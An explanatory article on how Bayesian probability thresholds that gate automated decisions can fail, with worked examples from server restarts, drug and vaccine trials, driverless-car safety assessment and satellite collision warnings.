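# How Bayesian inference fails when it gates automated decisions

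## How a Bayesian gate decides

Bayesian inference is a branch of statistics that represents what someone knows about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution and uses Bayes' theorem to update it as data come in. Scientists use it mostly to estimate quantities such as the mass of a planet or the effect of a drug. Automated systems also use it to decide whether to act. A system with a Bayesian gate computes the probability that an action will do harm and allows the action only if that probability is below a threshold.

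Such gates are used in several fields. An e-mail filter keeps a message out of the inbox if its contents make it likely enough to be junk. Satellite operators move a spacecraft when the computed probability of a collision gets too high. Software companies can release a change to all their users once the probability that it does damage, given the data, is low enough. In medicine, gates can stop trials early. One treatment arm of a bone-cancer trial, *Outcomes from a mechanistic biomarker multi-arm and randomised study of liposomal MTP-PE*, was to stop after the interim analysis if the predicted chance of success was below 10% or above 90%. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a gate for AI agents that would reject an action if a bound on its probability of harm was too high.

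A gate can go wrong in two directions. A false pass permits a harmful action; a false block stops a harmless one.

### From counts to a probability

Suppose a company lets a script restart its servers without supervision, and wants to know how likely the next restart is to fail. Call the unknown failure rate θ. Before looking at any records, the company needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. It also needs a likelihood, the probability of the observed records for each value of θ. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the distribution over θ once the records are in:

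p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

The denominator does not depend on θ. It only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so in practice we multiply the prior by the likelihood and rescale.

The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for a rate θ between 0 and 1. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a+b). If restarts fail independently, each with probability θ, then r failures in n restarts have a likelihood proportional to θ^r × (1−θ)^(n−r). Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The update adds the number of failures to a and the number of successes to b.

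The Beta(1, 1) prior is flat, so every rate is equally plausible at the outset, but it still carries some information. *The Stroke Hyperglycemia Insulin Network Effort (SHINE) trial*, which used this prior for both treatment groups, equates it to data from two patients, one success and one failure, or less than 1% of the information in a group of 250.

If one of 98 recorded restarts failed, the posterior is Beta(2, 98), with a mean of 2%. The posterior also gives a probability for any statement about θ. For instance, the true failure rate has a 3.9% chance of being above 5%.

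A gate often needs the probability of a future event rather than of a statement about θ. This is the posterior predictive probability, which averages the chance of the event over the whole posterior. The probability that the next restart fails equals the posterior mean, 2%. The probability of at least one failure in the next 100 restarts is 75%, compared with 87% if the rate were known to be exactly 2%. The predictive probability is lower because the true rate may well be below 2%, which would make 100 restarts without a failure unsurprising.

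The 2020 trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine used the same arithmetic to judge success. Here θ was the probability that a given case would occur in the vaccinated group rather than the placebo group. In *On Some Modeling Issues in Estimating Vaccine Efficacy*, Gasparini (2024) reconstructs how the prior, Beta(0.700102, 1), was chosen. The researchers apparently set its mean to match a vaccine efficacy of only 30%, a deliberately pessimistic figure, and the extra digits in 0.700102 probably come from rounding that mean from 0.4117647 to 0.4118. Eight cases in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group updated the prior to Beta(8.7, 163). The trial's final success rule required a posterior probability above 98.6% that efficacy exceeded 30%, and the actual probability was above 99.99%. Gasparini notes that the choice of prior made little difference because the evidence was so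 lopsided.

### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold follows from what the two errors cost. Take blocking as the baseline, with value zero. Let B be the gain from permitting a harmless action and L the loss from permitting a harmful one. If p is the probability of harm, permitting has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pL. That is positive exactly when

p < B / (B + L)

With B = 1 and L = 9,999, the threshold is 1 in 10,000. An action that is 99.9% likely to be harmless has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm, which is ten times the threshold, so the gate is right to block it given those costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about banks, for which it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also shows that the units do not matter and that any sensible table of costs for two actions and two outcomes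 reduces to one number, the threshold.

Since B and L measure the difference between permitting and blocking, B should include the harm from a false block. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 by annoying the customer, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore approve a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is below about 15%, but a $10,000 payment only if it is below about 2%. If the bank used one fixed threshold for all payments, it would make wrong decisions on some small or large ones, even with accurate probabilities.

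The formula also covers gates that lean towards permitting. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) describe a filter that blocked a message only if the probability that it was junk exceeded 99.9%, because they considered losing real mail far worse than seeing junk. Under the formula, that threshold implies that losing a real message is 999 times as bad as seeing a junk one.

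Some thresholds are set in other ways. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, gives the usual success rule for a trial as Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the required probability. Sponsors may choose c by minimising expected loss, by reading the posterior directly and judging whether a 1 − c chance of an ineffective drug is tolerable, or by adjusting c until an ineffective drug would succeed in no more than, typically, 2.5% of trials. The vaccine trial's 98.6% threshold was set by the third method.

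These approaches control different error rates, which are easy to confuse. According to the FDA guidance, a false positive in a Bayesian analysis is an error among the positive conclusions, while in classical statistics it is an error among the cases where no effect exists. If a gate's probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 ensures that fewer than 1 in 10,000 permitted actions do harm, but it doesn't limit the share of harmful actions that get through. Suppose 1 action in 20,000 is harmful and the gate's data contain nothing to distinguish it from the rest. Every action then gets a 1 in 20,000 probability of harm, so the gate permits them all, including every harmful one. This is the correct policy given the stated costs, but it would surprise an operator who expected the gate to catch harmful actions.

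### When the rule is optimal

For each possible set of data, the gate takes whichever option has the lower expected loss given those data. No other rule that uses the same data can have a lower average loss, because it would have to do better on at least one set of data, and the gate already takes the better option for every set.

This average is taken over both the prior and the likelihood, and so is the result about calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the documentation for the statistics program Stan, describes drawing a true value at random from the prior, simulating data from it, and computing the posterior. Over many such draws, 90% posterior intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. But for one particular true value, especially one that the prior makes improbable, the interval may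 miss far more often.

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved a more general version for a forecaster who issues a probability every day and learns the outcome the next. The days can be selected by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knows beforehand, such as picking all days with a forecast near 30%. If the selected set keeps growing, the gap between the average forecast for those days and the share of them on which the event happens shrinks to zero, with probability one. That probability is the forecaster's own, so the theorem shows that a consistent Bayesian must expect to be calibrated, however bad the forecasts really are. Dawid regarded this as a difficulty for the theory.

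Actual calibration also requires that the process that produced the data be among those the model allows. A model that meets this condition is well-specified, and one that doesn't is misspecified. Dawid shows that, under mild technical conditions, the forecasts approach the true probabilities if the model is well-specified, the prior rules out none of the model's possibilities, and enough data can determine the unknowns.

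A misspecified model can still look well calibrated. Suppose server restarts fail 2% of the time overall, but 30% of the time right after another failure. The model above, which treats restarts as independent, will settle on a forecast of 2%. Over the whole record 2% of restarts do fail, so a simple check shows no error. To find the error, someone has to check the restarts that follow a failure separately, a test Dawid recommends for just this kind of model. For those restarts, the forecast is too low by a factor of fifteen. Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecast very useful, because a weather forecaster who announced the long-run frequency of rain every day would be well calibrated.

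The favourable results therefore rest on conditions, and each is a place where a gate can break:

- The prior must match how often the different possibilities really occur among the cases the gate will meet.
- The likelihood must be right, which requires a well-specified model and an honest account of how noisy the data are.
- The computation must be exact, or close enough for the probability the gate uses. Beyond simple cases like the Beta distribution, software can only approximate the posterior.
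- The future must resemble the past. That includes the way inputs arise: nobody should be shaping them to get past the gate, and the gate's own decisions should not distort the data it learns from.
- B and L must be the real stakes.

### Why gating is harder than estimation

All statistical work relies on conditions like these, and much of it holds up well when they fail, because a slightly wrong estimate is usually still useful. These failures matter more in a gate, partly because its decision often depends on a small probability in the tail of a distribution, where there are few data and the assumptions largely determine the estimate.

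Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, give a simple example in which an experiment estimates an effect at two standard errors above zero. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the effect is really negative is about 1 in 40. Gelman and Yao think this is much too confident, because researchers tend to design studies whose standard errors are about as large as the effects they are looking for. They suggest that a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with a spread of one standard error, may be more reasonable. That prior halves the estimate and raises the chance of a negative effect to about 1 in 13. A gate that permits an action only when this chance is below 1 in 20 would therefore permit it under the flat prior and block it under the bell-shaped one. A stricter threshold can require far more data. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a flat Beta(1, 1) prior, the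 restart script would need 9,999 restarts without a failure before the predicted risk of failure on the next restart was low enough.

A gate also discards most of the posterior. Beta(2, 98) and Beta(200, 9800) both put the risk of the next restart at 2%, so a gate that uses only that number makes the same decision for both, although one is based on 98 restarts and the other on nearly 10,000. This is correct for a single restart with fixed losses, but not when the operator could run more tests first or is about to permit a thousand restarts that share the same unknown rate.

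Probabilities far from the threshold can be misleading too. The simplest Bayesian classifiers treat the features of a message as independent evidence when they are not, and Elkan notes that their probabilities are usually too extreme for most cases. Graham, in *A Plan for Spam*, an influential essay on mail filtering, set the threshold at 90% and observed that its position hardly mattered, because few messages scored in the middle of the range. The scores may bunch at the ends because the filter counts the same evidence several times. Elkan advises keeping the classifier's ranking of cases, which tends to be sound, and finding the threshold by experiment. Sahami and colleagues did something similar. They doubted that their filter's probabilities were accurate, and kept the 99.9% threshold after closely examining the values it produced.

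An automated gate usually lacks that close look. When an estimate is one standard error above zero, a flat prior gives an 84% probability that the effect is positive, enough to justify a bet at 5 to 1. Gelman and Yao observe that statisticians see that the result is noisy and ignore this probability. A gate with an 80% threshold acts on it every time. Dawid thought miscalibration fairly harmless in a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because people would use it tentatively and modify or drop it once its predictions failed to match reality. When the probabilities are small, that mismatch can be slow to appear. If permitted actions actually cause harm 1 time in 1,000, ten times the rate that a 1-in-10,000 threshold allows, there is still a 60% chance that the first 500 cause no harm.

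## Priors when failures are rare or have never been seen

A gate that guards against rare disasters has to estimate their probability from few past cases, and often from none. A clean record makes high failure rates unlikely, since a system that failed often would probably have failed by now. But it barely distinguishes between low rates, because any of them could easily have produced the same record. The relative probabilities of the low rates therefore depend almost entirely on the prior.

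### How many miles without a death?

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, show how much this matters for driverless cars. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. How far must a driverless car drive without a death before we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher?

Suppose each mile has the same probability X of a death, independently of every other mile. The probability of n miles without a death is then (1 − X)^n, which is very close to e^(−nX) when X is small. A classical test requires enough miles that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of recording no deaths. That happens when nX reaches 3.00, which at the human death rate takes 275 million miles, the figure in a much-cited RAND Corporation study. The 5% is the probability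 that a car with the human death rate passes the test, not the probability that a car that has passed is unsafe, which can't be calculated without a prior.

With the flat prior, Beta(1, 1), the answer is the same to within one mile. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is another standard choice for analysts who don't want to favour any particular rate, and a US nuclear-safety handbook suggests it. Under that prior nX only has to reach 1.92, so about 176 million miles are enough. The required mileage differs by almost 100 million miles between these two priors, although both are meant to express ignorance.

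Neither the flat prior nor the Jeffreys prior describes what anyone believes about a self-driving car. The flat prior gives a 50% chance that the car kills someone at least every other mile on average, and a 1 in 92 million chance that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance that it is that safe is about 1 in 15,000.

Zhao and colleagues propose a version of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which uses the least favourable posterior among all the priors that fit the beliefs an assessor can justify. CBI requires 69 million miles if the assessor is 90% sure before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure. The table also gives the probability, after 100 million miles without a death, that the car is no deadlier than a human driver.

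| Prior | Miles without a death needed for 95% | Probability after 100 million such miles |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 275 million | 66% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 176 million | 86% |
| CBI, 90% sure of a much safer car | 69 million | at least 96% |
| CBI, 10% sure of a much safer car | 476 million | at least 25% |

After those 100 million miles, a gate with a 95% threshold would permit the car under the third prior and block it under the other three.

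The two standard priors, flat and Jeffreys, give similar results once failures have been observed. Zhao and colleagues calculate the distance needed to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers when 43 people have died. The flat prior requires 6.40 billion miles and the Jeffreys prior 6.33 billion, a gap of 1%, compared with 56% when there were no deaths.

### How conservative Bayesian inference works

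CBI starts from the few claims an assessor is prepared to defend. In the driverless-car example, the assessor claims that the car has probability θ of meeting its engineering goal, a death rate of at most ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. The assessor also claims that the rate is certainly no lower than 10⁻¹⁵, because tyres and engines sometimes fail catastrophically however good the software is.

Infinitely many priors fit those two statements. Each one, combined with the driving record, gives a posterior probability that X is at most p, the rate for human drivers. CBI reports the smallest of these probabilities, and Zhao and colleagues prove where to find it:

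1. Any prior that fits can be replaced by one with the same posterior probability that puts all its weight on three rates: one that meets the goal, one between the goal and p, and one above p.
2. Moving weight from the middle rate to the one above p always lowers the confidence, so the worst prior has nothing in the middle.
3. The two remaining rates then move to wherever they do most damage. For a record without deaths, the good rate moves up to ε, where a clean record is least likely among cars that meet the goal. The bad rate moves down to p, where a clean record is most likely among cars that are too dangerous.

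The result is a prior with probability θ at ε and 1 − θ at p. After n miles without a death, it gives

Pr(X ≤ p | n) = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The odds that the car is safe enough start at θ/(1 − θ) and grow by a factor of e^(n(p − ε)), so they double about every 64 million miles. A 95% probability is odds of 19 to 1, so an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no road testing. One who is 90% sure starts at 9 to 1 and needs the odds to slightly more than double. One who is 10% sure starts at 1 to 9 and needs them to grow 171-fold.

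So CBI is conservative only relative to the stated beliefs. If the 90% is unjustified, so is the figure of 69 million miles. CBI removes the detail that a full prior adds without evidence, and this detail can matter a lot. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider software that acts only when called on, such as the protection system of a nuclear plant. The assessor wants a 99% probability that it will handle its next 46 calls correctly. With a flat prior, 4,602 calls without a failure are enough. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probability that the flat prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rate (below 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above that). With the worst prior that matches all three probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 calls without a failure. The tenfold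 difference comes entirely from the prior's shape within the ranges, which hardly anyone could claim to know.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that the worst prior for the expected death rate differs from the worst prior for the probability that the rate is below p. Using the prior from one calculation in the other gives an answer that is too optimistic.

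### Why testing can't support a tighter claim

Suppose the company's stated goal was a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and it now wants to claim that its car is 200 times safer. With the beliefs above, no amount of driving will support this claim. The assessor is 90% sure that the rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ but has not said how far below that it might be. One prior that fits these beliefs puts the whole 90% just under that rate, which gives a car 200 times safer a prior probability of zero. The posterior probability is then zero after any number of miles, and because CBI reports the worst case, its answer is also zero.

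Claims slightly weaker than the goal are possible but require a great many miles of driving, because a clean record barely distinguishes the claimed rate from the goal. To show that the rate is within 10% of the goal, CBI with 90% prior confidence needs about 69 billion miles, compared with 25 billion for the classical method.

Moving to a new city or a new software version raises a similar problem. In the 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues start with 69 million miles without a death in one city and ask how many more a second city requires. If the assessor is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it requires about 19 million. If the assessor is 80% sure, it requires about 170 million, more than the first city needed from scratch. The first city needed fewer miles because the assessor started with a strong direct belief that the car met its engineering goal there, and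 has no such belief for the second city.

CBI also assumes that the likelihood is correct. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor doubt that successive runs of the software are independent. Unless the assessor starts with enough confidence, a long failure-free record then eventually lowers that confidence, because the record might reflect a long stretch of easy conditions.

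### The real record in 2026

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives a pace of about two million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet would have passed the classical figure of 275 million miles in July.

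But people have died in crashes involving these cars. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an Arizona news report, describes one case from September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him and drove off. Whether this counts as a failure makes a large difference. The human figure of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ counts road deaths regardless of fault, so a like-for-like comparison should count this death too.

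With no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the flat prior gives a 95% probability that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, and one death lowers this to 79%. For CBI with 90% prior confidence, one death lowers it from 99.4% to less than 0.002%. This is because the worst prior now puts the good rate at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ instead of at ε. At that rate even one death is almost impossible, so a death is near-proof that the car missed its goal. The distance needed for 95% confidence rises from 69 million miles to 1.56 billion, or to about 920 million if the assessor sets the floor at 10⁻¹² instead. The choice of floor makes no practical difference when there are no deaths.

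Less severe crashes are common enough for the prior to matter little. By Waymo's count, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for the human benchmark. With that many crashes, switching between the flat and Jeffreys priors changes the estimated rate by only about 0.3%. This is strong evidence about injuries, but using it to draw conclusions about deaths requires an assumption about how the two are related.

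An average can also hide a particular danger. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to step in. Waymo's published comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets.

### Logs that leave out the type of failure

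The motorcyclist's death shows that a count of failures can leave out something important. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and finds that another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo in 48 of them. Other cases are harder to classify. One Waymo stopped in a freeway lane, and an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died.

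*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyses how such gaps can affect a safety assessment. In its example, a monitor in a driverless car checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. Its failures are either false passes or false blocks. The assessor is 90% sure that the total probability of failure is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and wants 95% confidence in a weaker bound.

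In the first scenario the monitor never fails, so there are no failures to label, and the number of decisions needed is the same whether or not the log records failure types.

In the second scenario, the monitor fails once after confidence in it has reached 95%. Salako and Muhammad calculate how many further decisions without a failure would restore that confidence. If the log doesn't record the type of failure, the number levels off at about 9 billion for very long records. If the log does record the type, and the assessor can also justify a lower bound of 10⁻¹⁵ on the probability of each type, the monitor needs about 10 trillion, roughly 1,000 times as many, after an initial run of 900 billion. If the log records the type but the assessor can justify a lower bound only on the total probability of failure, confidence drops to zero and never recovers.

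Suppose the failure was a false block. The assessor's beliefs limit the total probability of failure but not how it divides between false passes and false blocks. They therefore allow that good monitors might never make false blocks, in which case a single false block would prove that this monitor isn't a good one. An assessor who knows only that something failed can't draw that conclusion, and so remains more confident in the monitor. As a result, a worst-case analysis of the unlabelled log can be dangerously optimistic compared with a worst-case analysis of the full log.

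Missing labels don't bias the answer under any single prior, because the confidence from an unlabelled log is a weighted average of the confidences from all the labelled logs it could stand for. But taking the worst case after averaging can make the confidence too high, since an average can't be lower than its lowest part. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the worst case for every possible labelling and reporting the lowest, which takes three calculations for two failures of unknown type.

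The remedy is safe but can be useless in practice. It gives zero confidence after any failure if the assessor has a lower bound only on the total. The worst prior also depends on which type of failure happened, so nobody could have chosen it beforehand. Salako and Muhammad reply that an assessor could have held that prior, given the evidence, and that the resulting doubts are legitimate. Their figures are best read as a measure of how much a critic could still dispute, not as an estimate of how often the monitor fails.

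Better logs would help, but labelling them is hard because when the monitor intervenes and the car brakes safely, nobody sees what would have happened without the intervention. Analysts have to reconstruct it by simulation.

### A prior of zero

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so anything with a prior probability of zero keeps a posterior probability of zero, whatever the data. Suppose the company with the restart script is certain that the failure rate is at most 5%, and spreads its prior evenly between 0 and 5%. The script then fails 100 times in a row. The posterior concentrates just below 5%, the highest rate the prior allows, and the predicted risk for the next restart is 4.95%. A gate with a 5% threshold would permit that restart.

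A small change to the prior fixes this fault. If the company assigns a probability of 1 in a million to the script being broken and always failing, five failures in a row raise that probability to 95%. The gate that Bengio and colleagues propose for AI agents likewise requires a prior that gives the true hypothesis a nonzero probability.

CBI also gives some failure rates zero prior probability, including any below an assumed floor. Salako and Muhammad advise assessors who can't defend a floor to lower it, if necessary to zero, but with a floor of zero a single failure can permanently destroy all confidence. The two-point worst-case prior gives no weight to rates between its two points. In the example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues find that CBI needs 79 billion miles, about 12 times as many as the flat prior. That record points to a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, far below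 the rate for human drivers, but the worst-case prior excludes it. Zhao and colleagues defend the extra distance as being in the interest of public safety. With that much data, though, an assessor could reasonably justify a fuller prior.

### Flat on one scale, lopsided on another

Many statistical models work with the logit of a failure rate θ, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), instead of the rate itself. The logit is 0 for a rate of 50%, about −4.6 for a rate of 1%, and about −9.2 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. An analyst who wants to assume very little might give the logit a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100, which is almost flat across these values.

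This prior gives a 46% probability to failure rates below 1 in 10,000 and another 46% to rates above 9,999 in 10,000, which leaves about 7% for everything in between.

If the script then restarts a server ten times without a failure, this rules out the very high rates and leaves almost all the probability on the very low ones. Under the logit prior, the probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 rises to 95%, and the predicted risk for the next restart is 0.08%. With a flat prior on the failure rate itself, those figures become 0.1% and 8.3%. A gate with a 1% threshold would permit the next restart under the logit prior and block it under the flat one, even though both analysts could say they had used a nearly flat prior.

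The general problem, according to Gelman and Yao, is that weak priors lead to conclusions that are too strong, and they point out that nearly every textbook recommends such priors. In another of their examples, an analyst compares a model where some factor affects the outcome with one where it doesn't. Widening the prior on the size of the effect from a standard deviation of 10 to 1,000 hardly changes the estimated effect, but it shifts the odds between the models by a factor of about 100. If the odds were even under the narrower prior, the probability that the factor matters falls from 50% to about 1%. A flat prior on a satellite's position can also make a collision look unlikely.

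### Priors that users can't see

Bayesians can reply that every way of judging a clean record depends on assumptions, and that stating a prior at least lets other people see and dispute them. For example, anyone who takes the classical figure of 275 million miles to mean a 95% probability that the car is safe has in effect adopted the flat prior, including its 50% chance of a death at least every other mile.

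Gelman and Yao argue for treating priors this way. They prefer to think of a prior as a set of assumptions, and they reject the view that it is beyond criticism because it records someone's beliefs. If the posterior makes no sense, the analyst can find out which assumption was wrong. Gelman and Yao also recommend testing a decision rule on imaginary results, much as the sponsors of drug trials simulate how often a design would approve an ineffective drug. The hundred failed restarts are such a test, and they immediately show the 5% ceiling.

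The reply works for an analyst who can see the prior, understands it and has time to change it. Users of an automated gate typically see only its decision, or at most a probability. Publishing the prior doesn't always solve this. The Covid-19 vaccine trial published its prior, and Gasparini still had to reconstruct where 0.700102 came from. That did no harm with 170 cases, but with no failures on record the choice of prior could have decided the outcome. The logit prior above could stay in a gate's public source code for years, and readers could mistake it for caution.

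Operators could do better by publishing the prior belief someone would need for the gate to permit the action. After 100 million miles without a death, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) gives 95% confidence only to an assessor who was about 87% sure, before the driving began, that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers. A regulator or a passenger can question that 87% without knowing any statistics. Operators could also run the gate with several defensible priors. If the decisions differ, there isn't enough data to decide, and the gate should refer the decision to a person or wait for more evidence.

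Someone would still have to justify the 87%. Zhao and colleagues (2020) suggest starting with the share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that turned out to have no dangerous faults, then reducing it to allow for doubts about those data. They acknowledge that further investigation is needed into how to support beliefs as strong as those driverless cars require.

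## Poor data that make a hazard look unlikely: satellite collision warnings

Satellites in low orbit regularly pass close to debris and to one another. Before each close approach, the operator must decide whether to move the satellite. Most operators use a Bayesian gate, which keeps the satellite on course if the computed probability of a collision is below a threshold, usually 1 in 10,000. A false pass means staying on course and colliding, and a false block means moving when the objects would have missed each other anyway.

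When failures are rare and data are thin, the answer depends largely on the prior. Poor tracking data cause a worse problem for satellite collision warnings, because they make a collision look unlikely. If the data are bad enough, the computed probability is low even when two objects are heading straight for each other.

### From tracking data to a collision probability

Balch, Martin and Ferson set out the standard calculation in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (2017). Software estimates the position and velocity of both objects from tracking data, projects them forward to the moment of closest approach, and works out how large the errors in these estimates may be. Subtracting one position from the other gives the estimated gap between them. The objects pass each other so fast that their relative motion is almost a straight line, and the calculation only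 needs the plane at right angles to that line.

In this plane, the posterior for the true gap is a bell-shaped distribution centred on the estimate. The objects collide if the gap is smaller than R, their combined radius. The collision probability is therefore the share of the posterior that falls inside a circle of radius R around a gap of zero. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) points out that this calculation tacitly assumes a flat prior over positions in the plane.

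Let D be the estimated gap, and suppose the tracking error has the same standard deviation S in both directions. If S is several times larger than R, the collision probability is approximately

p ≈ (R² / 2S²) × e^(−D² / 2S²)

The second factor measures how compatible the estimate is with a direct hit. It rises towards 1 as the error grows, because a large error could produce almost any estimate. The first factor compares the size of the target with the spread of the posterior, and it shrinks towards zero as the error grows. The collision probability therefore rises at first, peaks when S is about 0.7 times D, and then falls. Engineers call this fall probability dilution.

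The table shows exact values for two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres and an estimated gap of 50 metres.

| Tracking error (S) | Collision probability |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.0013% |
| 16 m | 0.21% |
| 35 m | 1.5% |
| 200 m | 0.12% |
| 1,600 m | 0.0020% |

With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, the operator stays on course in the first and last cases. In the first, the tracking shows that the objects will almost certainly miss. In the last, it shows almost nothing. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare the two cases to knowing different things about two cars in a large car park. Someone who knows they are at opposite ends can be sure they aren't side by side. Someone who knows only that both are in the car park would also think that unlikely, but could easily learn otherwise by looking.

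The same pattern can cause alarm when tracking improves. Carpenter and colleagues cite the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent example. As astronomers collect observations of such an object, the error shrinks and the computed probability of an impact climbs. The probability usually falls again only once the error is small.

Dilution would be correct if the error were real movement. Balch and colleagues imagine a tumbling satellite that is certain to collide unless its operator fires a thruster, which can only push it in a random direction. The more variable the push, the better the chance of a miss. A worse measurement, however, doesn't move either object. Dilution also means that adding a safety margin to the error can make a manoeuvre less likely. According to Carpenter and colleagues, suppliers of tracking data often want to add such a margin to their stated errors. When the error is already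 large, doubling it cuts the computed probability to about a quarter.

### How many collisions the gate would miss

For a given tracking error S and combined radius R of the two objects, the computed probability of collision is highest when the estimated gap is zero, where it equals 1 − e^(−R²/2S²). If the tracking error is 10 times the combined radius, this maximum is 1 − e^(−1/200), or about 0.5%. An operator will then compute a probability of at least 99.5% that the satellite is safe, even if it is on a collision course. Balch and colleagues consider ratios above 10 normal, since satellites measure metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres, or kilometres when the forecast is more than a week ahead.

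The ceiling also determines how often the gate misses a real collision. When two objects are on a head-on course, tracking errors scatter the estimated gap so that the factor e^(−D²/2S²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The computed probability is the ceiling multiplied by this factor, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is the threshold divided by the ceiling.

Balch and colleagues used the threshold of 4.4 in 10,000 above which NASA's collision-warning team, CARA, treated an encounter as high risk. The last column applies the same formula to the 1-in-10,000 threshold.

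| Error as a multiple of combined radius | Highest possible probability | Head-on collisions flagged at 4.4 in 10,000 | Flagged at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50% | 91.2% | 98% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 64.8% | 92% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 0% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 0% | 0% |

At the higher threshold, the detection rate reaches zero when the ratio is about 33.7, so for two objects with a combined radius of five metres, no collision can trigger the gate until the error is below about 170 metres. At the lower threshold, the detection rate reaches zero when the ratio is about 71. Glancing collisions give nearly the same results.

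Morris, Hejduk and Newman applied this calculation in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* to the tracking errors that three satellites faced between 2021 and 2024. They assumed a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a decision one day before closest approach. On average, the gate would have flagged 71% of direct hits on the Earth-observation satellite Terra, 70% on the weather satellite NOAA 20, and 39% on the Fermi gamma-ray telescope. These figures cover only objects that the tracking network can detect.

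The detection rate can be low even when the probabilities are correct. As with any gate, the threshold limits how often an ignored encounter ends in a collision. It doesn't limit the share of collisions that the gate misses, which can be large because operators ignore so many encounters.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a basic rule of probability. The probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to 1, so any belief not assigned to a collision is assigned to safety. With poor data, an analyst might prefer to assign little belief to either.

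Their false confidence theorem generalises this. Whatever the true value of the unknown quantity, and for any probability and any frequency below 100%, there is some false statement to which the posterior will assign at least that probability at least that often over repeated draws of the data. The theorem requires only that the posterior has a density with a finite peak.

The proof is short. Suppose we want a false statement that gets at least 99% belief in at least 95% of data sets:

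1. Since the peak of the posterior density is always finite, there is some height that it stays below in at least 95% of data sets.
2. Draw a region around the true value, small enough that its volume times this height is at most 1%.
3. In those data sets, the posterior gives the region a probability of at most 1%. It therefore gives at least 99% to the statement that the true value lies outside the region, which is false.

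More data don't remove the problem, because the region can always be made smaller. But the theorem implies little about any particular gate, because the region depends on the unknown true value and may be absurdly small. If the real gap is 73 metres, one such statement is that the gap is not within a millimetre of 73 metres, which no operator would ask about. Operators ask whether the gap is smaller than R, a distance fixed in advance by the size of the objects. The detection rates show that poor tracking makes the posterior unreliable for this question, but the theorem alone could not have established that.

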